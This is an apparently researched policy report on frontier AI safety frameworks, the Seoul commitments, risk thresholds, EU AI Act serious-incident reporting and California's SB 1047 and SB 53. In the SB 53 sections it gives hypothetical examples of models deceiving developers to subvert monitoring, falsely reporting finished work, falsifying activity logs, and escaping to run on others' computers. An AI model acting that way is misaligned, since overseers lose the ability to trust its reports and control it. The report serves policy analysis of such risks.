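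The testing schedule was also looser. DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute. A critical forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, describes DeepMind's buffer as at least sixfold. If the buffer were exactly sixfold, the second test could, in the worst case, come just as the model became dangerous.

| | Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | OpenAI, beta framework | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 |
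|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times, as an aim |
| Who measures | Company staff, with outside experts helping to design tests | The company's Preparedness team | Company staff |
| Who decides on the response | Mostly unspecified; the chief executive and security chief meet if a model has passed the next level | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Unspecified |
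| Who can change the rule | The board, after consulting the Trust | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the change | Unspecified |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Stop deployment or development until the score falls | Hold, or use "additional protocols" |
| Outside checks | Audits suggested for ASL-4 | Independent audits, as often as the company chooses | Still exploring |

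All three companies used their own employees to test the models they wanted to release. OpenAI had the most detailed procedure, in which a Safety Advisory Group would review the Preparedness team's evidence and recommend a response. But OpenAI's leadership appointed the group's members and could make decisions without it. Anthropic's management needed the board's approval to loosen its policy, while OpenAI's management could loosen its framework unless the board intervened.

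### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the same voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

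That is a strong promise, but each company would set its own thresholds and assess its own risks. The companies agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". They could also change their approach if they published the change and their reasons. They agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, but did not specify who should do so.

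Governments promised less. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed to work together on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon. If they had finished that work, companies would have had an outside standard for their own thresholds.

There were already reasons to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four developers had agreed at the previous summit, in November 2023, to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not given it this access. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

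The promise to publish a framework was the easiest part of the Seoul text to check. In August 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted only three signatories with detailed policies, all published before or just before the summit. The number of signatories later grew to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The commitments set no penalty for missing it.

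### Karnofsky's tripwires

In the September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky argued that a commitment gives a company a schedule. If the company expects a model to reach a dangerous capability in two years, it knows how soon it needs better security and can hire people to build it. He also argued that if nobody can release a powerful model without good safeguards, companies have a reason to compete to build those safeguards first. Karnofsky had worked on these ideas with METR, and he disclosed in the paper that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

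Karnofsky expected voluntary commitments to be only a first stage. He thought more companies and governments would publish them over the next year or two, and that formal standards and outside audits would follow. Regulators could then turn the practices that had worked into law, perhaps as soon as late 2026.

The companies had not explained how they chose their thresholds. In December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed that a tripwire should mark a capability that might arrive fairly soon, that developers can test for, and that could plausibly cause great harm. As a rough guide, Karnofsky looked for a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. The safeguards should also be difficult to build, because a company has no reason to wait for a tripwire before taking an easy precaution.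 Large-scale fraud might not meet the damage criterion, since banks could improve their defences after the first incidents.

Karnofsky proposed six tripwires. Two concerned chemical and biological weapons, one for a model that could guide a novice and one for a model that could greatly improve a government's weapons programme. Two concerned cyberattacks. The last two were for a model that made professional persuasion far cheaper and a model that could do the work of a leading company's AI researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

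One of Karnofsky's cyber tripwires is the ability to find valuable new software flaws, or ways to exploit them, dramatically faster. Defenders need time to fix each flaw, and a sudden surge of serious ones could overwhelm them. NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that relied largely on two exploits, did an estimated $10 billion in damage, so Karnofsky thought it plausible that a large supply of similar exploits could cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

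To test for the capability, the developer would give experienced security researchers early access to the model, teach them to use it well, and measure whether they found and exploited flaws much faster than before. Whoever adopted the tripwire would have to decide how large a speedup would trigger it. If the model triggered it, the developer would study whether the model helped attackers more than defenders before releasing it widely. Depending on the answer, the developer might need safeguards strong enough to stop government-backed hackers from misusing the model or stealing its weights.

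Karnofsky admitted that the case for this tripwire was probably weaker than for some of the others, because software companies might use the same model to find and fix their flaws first. The response is also not fully automatic, because it begins with another assessment, and the developer could still conclude that no restriction is necessary. The right response is even less certain for persuasion. Karnofsky suggested that it might sometimes be best to let everyone use the model for persuasion, so that people who ignore the rules gain no advantage.

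He also wanted developers to describe a "limit eval" for each tripwire, the hardest relevant test anyone could in principle run within about a year. For biological weapons, this might mean having the model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory project as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed, nobody would have a practical way left to show that it lacked the dangerous capability, so the developer should assume it might well have it. Developers could also use the limit eval to design cheaper tests, because a model that fails at one necessary step of the project would probably fail at the whole project.

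### Thresholds based on risk

A model's capabilities are only a rough guide to its danger, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how well prepared their targets are. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed starting from the amount of risk society is willing to accept. Other industries already do this. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

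Under their proposal, a company or regulator would first set a limit on the probability of a given harm. It would then map the ways a model could lead to that harm, work out how capable the model could become before the risk exceeded the limit, and use that level of capability as the threshold.

Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack that kills a thousand people. If someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years and would almost certainly fail without the model, then the model can give each attempt at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Karnofsky had suggested a tripwire at more than 10%, which would be a hundred times too high. But if a serious attempt happens only once every thousand years, 10% is the right figure. Nobody knows how often people would try, so a company could defend either threshold.

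Koessler and colleagues argued that a risk limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and makes it easier to treat different dangers consistently. However, the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They therefore recommended using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those thresholds until risk estimates improve. They also thought regulators had a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

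In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) suggested numerical risk thresholds for Anthropic's safety levels. They cited a survey of the maximum risk that other industries and countries tolerated for accidents killing at least 1,000 people, which ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. They tentatively suggested a figure from that range for ASL-4 and one a hundred times lower for ASL-3. Anthropic's early guess at an ASL-4 threshold was a model that had become the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that the risk from AI would roughly match the existing risk, which some research put at about 1 in 100 per year for a biological catastrophe. On that reading, Anthropic's threshold was a hundred times higher than the most permissive limit in the survey.

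The comparison is shaky because it depends on a very uncertain estimate of the existing risk, and because Anthropic had called its ASL-4 ideas speculative. But the uncertainty also supports their main criticism. If a threshold is relative to the existing risk, a company can move it by choosing a different estimate of that risk. In March 2025, however, capabilities were still the most common basis for companies' thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

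### Early objections and the replies

Karnofsky agreed that the companies' thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. He thought this was tolerable in 2024, because models still did so badly on the easy tests that the exact thresholds hardly mattered. This was a fair defence of the early policies, but it would no longer hold once models began to pass those tests, which is when the commitments were supposed to take effect.

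Anderson-Samways and colleagues praised Anthropic's commitment to pause and wanted other companies to copy it. But they objected that the policy did not require outside verification until ASL-4, and asked for outsiders to check every test result from ASL-3 onwards. They also found almost no duty to tell a government when a model crossed a threshold such as ASL-3. The only exception they identified was an emergency in which someone else, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions.

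*Taking control* (2023), a paper on the risk of human extinction from AI, rejected the whole approach. It objected that nobody could enforce the policies and that developers would not act until a model was already dangerous. It also objected that companies didn't have to specify their responses and could drop their promises if they feared a competitor. Some of this was unfair to Anthropic, which had set out its response step by step and designed its buffer so that it would act before a model became dangerous. The objection about unspecified responses fits DeepMind's later framework better. But Anthropic's buffer was only as reliable as the tests behind it, and the objection about enforcement applied to all three companies.

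Karnofsky largely agreed with the critics about enforcement. He wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He favored starting with voluntary promises because companies could try out tests and safeguards immediately, while thorough research on each part might take years, during which the models would keep improving.

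The companies kept the right to amend their policies, reasoning correctly that a fixed text would soon be out of date. OpenAI called its framework a living document, and Anthropic compared its work to building an aeroplane while flying it. But the right to correct a bad threshold also lets a company weaken one it finds inconvenient, and outsiders can object to a published change but have no power to stop it. Developers used this freedom to amend extensively in 2025 and 2026, once their models approached the thresholds.

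The fear of losing to a less careful rival was harder to answer. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, and pointed to wording from METR. That clause would let a company continue past its own limits if it had strong reason to think that other developers were going ahead with comparably dangerous models and it had run out of other ways to reduce the risk. The company would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and help governments restrain all developers, including itself. Anthropic's emergency clause was narrower, since it required the prospect of imminent global catastrophe and consultation with governments.

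## 2024–2025: the European Union writes a duty to report serious incidents

Critics of the early if-then commitments objected that nobody could enforce them. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, at least requires companies to report serious incidents. It imposes two separate duties, which apply to different companies.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. This authority is the national regulator that checks products on sale. A provider is an organisation that develops or commissions a system and releases it under its own name. High-risk systems include safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts, and systems for sensitive tasks such as screening job applicants or running a water supply.

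Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Models with systemic risk are the most advanced of those that companies can adapt to many tasks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

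Article 55 doesn't set a reporting deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission, added deadlines in July 2025. *Article 73*, a page from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reproduces the Act's duty on high-risk systems, and the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers incidents. The experts who led the work on that chapter of the Code assumed that only about five to 15 companies would come under it, but warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

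### The four kinds of harm

Both duties rely on the definition in Article 3(49), which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm.

One kind of serious incident is a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. Every death is serious enough to count, but someone has to connect it to the AI. If a hospital's software wrongly marks a patient as low priority, a nurse relies on the result and the patient dies while waiting, the provider can't blame only the nurse, because the definition includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly". The provider might still argue that the patient would have died anyway. Article 73 requires a report once the provider finds a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, so the provider can't wait for proof. For injuries and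 illness, the provider also has to judge whether the harm is serious. The Code specifies that mental harm counts as well as physical harm.

The definition also covers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. On a literal reading, the word "irreversible" excludes even a power cut that leaves a million people without electricity for a day, because the power is restored. The provider would have to report it only if it also caused one of the other harms. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes disruption of critical infrastructure without requiring it to be serious or irreversible.

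An infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination, also counts as a serious incident. The definition sets no minimum severity for these infringements, so a single unlawful rejection by a recruitment system could qualify. But the provider has to reach a legal conclusion about its own product within days, though a court might take years to reach one, and filing the report comes close to telling a regulator that somebody broke the law.

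The remaining category is serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no monetary threshold for this harm, unlike the American rule on minor crashes of driverless cars. Damage of €50,000 could ruin a small shop but hardly matter to an airline, and the definition doesn't specify whether a provider should judge seriousness by the amount or by the effect on the victim.

All four categories require actual harm, so a near miss doesn't count. The definition refers to an AI system, while Article 55 concerns models. The Code deals with this mismatch by covering harm that the involvement of a developer's model led to, directly or indirectly.

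### The reporting clocks

The deadlines depend on the type of harm.

| | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
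| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| What starts the clock | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Interim reports | None required, but an incomplete first report needs a complete one later | At least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident |
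| Final report | No fixed deadline | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |

These are the latest permitted dates. Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a likely causal link, and the Code allows developers to miss its deadlines only in "exceptional circumstances".

The Code and Article 73 can set different deadlines for the same incident because their reporting periods may start at different times. If a company learned on 3 March of a fire that badly damaged a customer's warehouse, and discovered on 20 March that its AI had switched off the sprinklers, the Code would give it 15 days from the discovery, until 4 April. Under Article 73, if the period started with the news of the fire, the deadline would be 18 March, before the company knew that its AI had played any part. The company could reasonably argue that it wasn't aware of a "serious incident"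 until it knew about the AI. However, the period can also start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If the warehouse's owner knew from the beginning what had happened to the sprinklers, the company might already be late on 20 March.

The first report under the Code must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the model's role. It must also explain what the developer has done and what it recommends the authorities do. The root-cause analysis can come later. An incident is "resolved" once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks, so the developer largely controls when the 60-day deadline for the final report starts. If it files its first report on day 5 and resolves the incident on day 120, it owes updates by days 33, 61, 89 and 117, and the final report by day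 180. The AI Office would then know about the incident in the first week but might wait six months for a full explanation.

It is less clear when the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applies, because Article 3(49) of the Act doesn't list cyberattacks or stolen weights among its harms. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority over any competing interpretation, so a developer could argue that it must report a break-in only if the break-in also caused a listed harm, such as serious damage to property. But a special deadline for cybersecurity breaches would then be unnecessary, and under the Code's preamble, signatories should interpret the text in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The broader reading, that a break-in must be reported even without a listed harm, seems better, but a developer's lawyers could defend the narrower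 one.

The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release, while Article 73 covers only systems on the EU market. An incident during a developer's own tests could therefore fall under the Code. But since the incidents of 2026, one of which OpenAI reported to the Commission, lawyers have disputed whether the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

### Near misses and admissions

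Signatories to the Code must consider near misses when they identify a model's risks, and must include any relevant near-miss data when they report a serious incident. They don't have to report a near miss by itself.

A developer must also reassess its safety framework if near misses involving its own or similar models suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable. It must update its Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, if a near miss seriously weakens that explanation. It must give the AI Office the new version, with a note on what changed and why, within five business days of approving it.

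The AI Office can therefore learn of a near miss even though nobody has to report it. This is close to Ortega's proposal to treat any event that weakens a developer's safety argument as an incident. But Ortega would give the developer 24 hours, while the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. Under the Code, the developer also judges whether the near miss weakened its safety argument enough to require an update.

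Developers may hesitate to report even an obvious serious incident if they expect the report to be used as evidence against them. Signatories to the Code therefore recognise in its preamble that reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing". In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but warns that the principle may not hold in practice.

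That doubt is reasonable, because the sentence offers no immunity. American pilots who report a violation in time can avoid a fine or suspension, but the Code doesn't stop the Commission from penalising a developer for what it reports. The Act's confidentiality rules do protect the report, which probably makes reporting less damaging to the developer than public disclosure would be. Even so, the final report must describe any failure of the developer's safeguards, and the developer's lawyers are likely to review that part closely before submission.

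### The draft guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published only a draft, almost eight weeks late, together with a reporting template. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) gives 7 November as the deadline for comments.

The draft explains the Act's terms for providers of high-risk systems. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, its examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. These examples are broad, but a provider must report a malfunction only if it leads to one of the four harms. An hour of downtime that causes none of them does not have to be reported.

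Sidhu and colleagues criticised the vague terms in the Commission's reporting template. It includes an incident's start date, end date and date of detection but doesn't define them. The "end date" could mean the day the provider fixed the system, the day the harm stopped or the day somebody repaired the damage. It is also unclear whether approximate dates are acceptable. The questions about the cause are simply what went wrong and what the likely reason was. Sidhu and colleagues warned that such open questions can produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. They also found that the template mainly covers harm to users, while the OECD's version covers a wider range of people and organisations.

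Some of this looseness is sensible in a first report, which a provider may have to write before it understands the incident. Vague dates are harder to excuse, because a regulator needs clear dates to tell whether a report arrived on time. And if two companies define "end date" differently, nobody can compare how quickly they stopped the harm.

The Commission has also published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The draft guidance covers only Article 73, so it doesn't settle how soon "without undue delay" is for a developer that hasn't signed the Code.

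The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), expected a final version of the guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission listed the guidance as work in progress in November 2025, and in May 2026 its website still described both the guidance and the template as drafts. No final version appears to have been published since.

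### Whether Article 73 applies yet

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. Those sections will apply to systems for sensitive tasks such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

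However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The duty in Article 73 falls on providers of high-risk systems, so on the most natural reading, it is in force but doesn't bind anyone until those rules apply.

The Omnibus also confirms that if a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The same holds for later copies of the same model. A company that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without any duty under Article 73, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

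Some systems have their own reporting rules. Under Article 73, providers of AI in medical devices report only infringements of fundamental rights, since medical-device law already covers deaths and injuries. The Omnibus also moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, out of the Act's main rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements, including on incident reporting, into the machinery law by August 2028.

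Article 55 already applies. Its duty on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to a consolidated text of *Article 113*, which sets the Act's start dates. The Commission's power to fine their providers began a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Article 55 was therefore the relevant EU reporting duty for the incidents of 2026.

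### After a report arrives

Article 73 requires both the provider and the national authority to act. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might hide the cause. The national authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days and tell the Commission about the incident whether or not it has acted. Its options under EU product law include ordering a recall or banning sales, but it decides what is appropriate. A week is very little time to investigate a complicated system, so the authority may reasonably begin by asking questions.

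Article 55 and the Code set no deadline for the AI Office to respond. The developer must carry out most of the required response. A signatory must take the incident into account when it assesses a model's risks. If it finds them unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it "as necessary", and then assess the risks again. This works like an if-then commitment monitored by a regulator, but the developer still decides whether the condition has been met.

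Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, obtain access to it and order its recall. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may use these powers after an incident report but doesn't have to.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems, as opposed to models. It made the Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to explain how a system works. It can fine the company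 for breaking any applicable rule in the Act, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. It can also accept a company's promises to improve and make them legally binding, which the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 were not.

These fines are large enough to change the earlier calculation of when a company gains by reporting. If reporting costs €500,000 and the chances are the same as before, 30% for discovery and 50% for a finding that the event was reportable, a fine of about €3.3 million would make reporting the cheaper choice. That is about 1% of the maximum fine for a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion, which is €300 million. But if unclear wording cut the chance of a finding that the event was reportable from 50% to 5%, the fine would have to be about €33 million, and the Commission may not want to impose that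 on a company with a defensible reading of the rule. Clearer definitions would probably increase reporting more than a higher maximum fine would.

The AI Office also needs people who can interpret the reports. When the Code appeared, the experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They wrote that, because of urgent deadlines, nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, which would help the Office learn of incidents that companies hadn't reported. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but gives no figure.

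### A burst pipe under both duties

An invented accident shows how much depends on interpretation. A small software company sells a system, built on a frontier developer's general-purpose model, that controls the pumps and valves of a town's water supply. One night the system misreads a sensor and closes the wrong valve, and the pressure bursts a pipe. The flood does €300,000 of damage to a pumping station, and 40,000 homes have no water for nine hours. One resident, who uses a dialysis machine at home, spends the night in hospital and recovers.

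If this happened in October 2026, the software company probably wouldn't have to report it, because the rules on high-risk systems wouldn't apply yet. If the release and the accident both happened in 2028, the company would first have to decide whether the system was a safety component. It might have sold the system as a way to save electricity, and according to the Omnibus's preamble, a system that only improves efficiency has no safety function. But a component also qualifies if its failure endangers people or property, and the flood is good evidence that this system's failure does.

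The company would then assess each harm. The loss of water was serious but reversible, so it probably doesn't count as a disruption of critical infrastructure. A night in hospital may or may not count as serious harm to health. The flood damage is the strongest reason to report, though the company could argue that €300,000 is modest for a water utility. If it accepts that the damage was serious, it has 15 days to tell the national authority. That period may start on the night of the accident, when the utility found out. The authority then has seven days to take measures.

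The frontier developer, which has signed the Code, reads about the flood in a newspaper on day 8. It learns on day 20 that the system used its model, so its report would be due by day 35. It could blame the software company for failing to check the model's output, but the words "directly or indirectly" make that a weak excuse. It could argue more convincingly that none of the harm was serious. It would then treat the flood as a near miss and ask whether it needed to update its Model Report. One wrongly closed valve is unlikely to change its assessment of risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, so it would send the AI Office nothing.

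An impartial reader would probably expect both companies to report because of the damaged pumping station. But if neither did, a regulator would have trouble proving that either had broken the rules.

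## 2024–2026: California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident

Under the EU's definition, a company generally has to report a serious incident only after it has harmed somebody or something. California's legislature first passed a broader bill, which required developers to report an incident once it raised the risk of a disaster. The governor vetoed that bill, and the law that replaced it usually requires a report only after someone has died or been injured. New York and Illinois then adopted the same definition as California.

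### SB 1047, the vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), mainly covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A developer would have had to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways: the model acting on its own without a user's request; someone stealing, leaking or gaining unauthorised access to its weights; a critical failure of the developer's controls; or unauthorised use of the model to cause a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

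If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon, the developer would have had to report the theft even if the thieves never used the model. The word "demonstrably" was the weak point, because the bill didn't specify how much the risk had to rise. A developer could have argued that a particular thief posed little danger.

The developer had 72 hours to report an incident to the state's Attorney General, starting when it learned of the incident or knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. A security team with good evidence therefore couldn't have delayed the deadline by waiting to confirm the incident.

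Before training a model, the developer would also have needed the ability to shut it down completely, including every copy under its control. Its safety protocol would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown. This is close to a legally required if-then commitment, although the developer would have chosen the conditions. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

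Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards without considering how risky a model's use was (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). After the veto, he commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

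### How the definition narrowed in 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped most of the safety requirements in favour of disclosure. The version of 8 July 2025 listed four kinds of "critical safety incident". A developer had to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any case in which a model deceived it to get around its controls, except in a test designed to produce that behaviour. These two kinds had to be reported even if they caused no harm. Loss of control counted only if it caused death, injury or financial damage. The remaining kind was harm from a catastrophe. The bill was clearer than SB 1047 in one respect, because a developer that discovered a theft of weights didn't have to judge how much the risk had risen.

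A week later, Wiener agreed to committee amendments that added a fifth kind of incident, which would occur when a model first reached a dangerous-capability or catastrophic-risk threshold set by its developer. Developers would also have had to publish what they would do at each threshold. If a model reached one, its developer would have had to carry out the published response and tell the Attorney General within 15 days.

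The July amendments also added independent audits, which the committee defended by arguing that nobody would let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. The audits would begin in 2030, four years after the law was due to start, because there were still few qualified auditors.

By September, Wiener's bill no longer included the fifth kind of incident or the audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), analyzing the 5 September version, wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns".

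| | SB 1047 | SB 53 with the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Report if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Always report | Report only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Report unrequested autonomous behaviour that raises the risk | Report if it causes death, injury or property loss | Report only if it causes death or bodily injury |
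| Model deceives its developer | No separate category | Report unless a test was designed to elicit it | As in July, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a threshold | No duty to report | Report | No duty to report |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
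| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No specific duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million, for the gravest violations | $1 million |

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups had asked for some of these changes. In July they called the bill's definitions vague and contradictory. They objected that it covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and that ordinary software could already "assist in a cyberattack". In the September version, a catastrophe had to arise from a single incident, and a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. If a model committed 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the $2 billion total would have passed the July bill's $1 billion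 threshold for a catastrophe, but under the enacted law a developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident.

Chamber of Progress, another trade group, objected that companies might be investigated for what a model could enable rather than for what it had done. The new requirement of actual harm addressed that objection, though the committee attributed the narrowing to opponents in general. In September, the trade groups still wanted further changes.

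### The four kinds of incident

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

A developer must now report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If criminals copy the weights and use the model to empty bank accounts, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under this heading. The change also made the rule harder to apply. A theft of weights is a fairly plain fact, but the developer must now also find out whether the thieves' use of the model injured anyone.

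Loss of control is also reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that escapes its developer's systems and runs on someone else's computers for a month wouldn't qualify by itself. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so even after an injury a developer could argue that the incident was a malfunction rather than a loss of control.

Another category covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.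 The law excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in similar form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

It is unclear whether an attack that killed 30 people would count. A prosecutor could argue that a risk of more than 50 deaths had materialised, even though fewer people died. But the more natural reading is that the full figures are the threshold for this category, and two legal researchers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), read it this way in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

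Only the category on deception requires no actual harm. It has five conditions, and an event must meet all of them.

- **The model uses "deceptive techniques".** The law doesn't define these. A model that breaks through a security barrier without hiding what it is doing may not qualify.
- **The deception is against the developer.** Lying to a customer or to another company doesn't count.
- **Its purpose is to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** A model that falsely reports that it has finished a programming task has deceived its developer, but it may not have got around any control.
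- **It happens outside a test designed to elicit "this behavior".** If a developer is testing a model's hacking skills and the model unexpectedly falsifies its activity logs, the exception probably doesn't apply, because the test wasn't designed to produce deception.
- **It "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".** The law doesn't specify what the risk should be compared with, or how large an increase is material.

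The last condition was new in September 2025 and is probably the hardest to meet. If an authority had an 80% chance of proving each of the five conditions, and they were independent, it would have only a 33% chance of proving them all. Whether the rules covered the Hugging Face intrusion later depended on these conditions.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often must investigate to establish whether a model was deceptive or whether an event reveals a greater danger. They think reporting should help produce that information, so it makes little sense to require reports only from developers who already have it.

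### What the state receives

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

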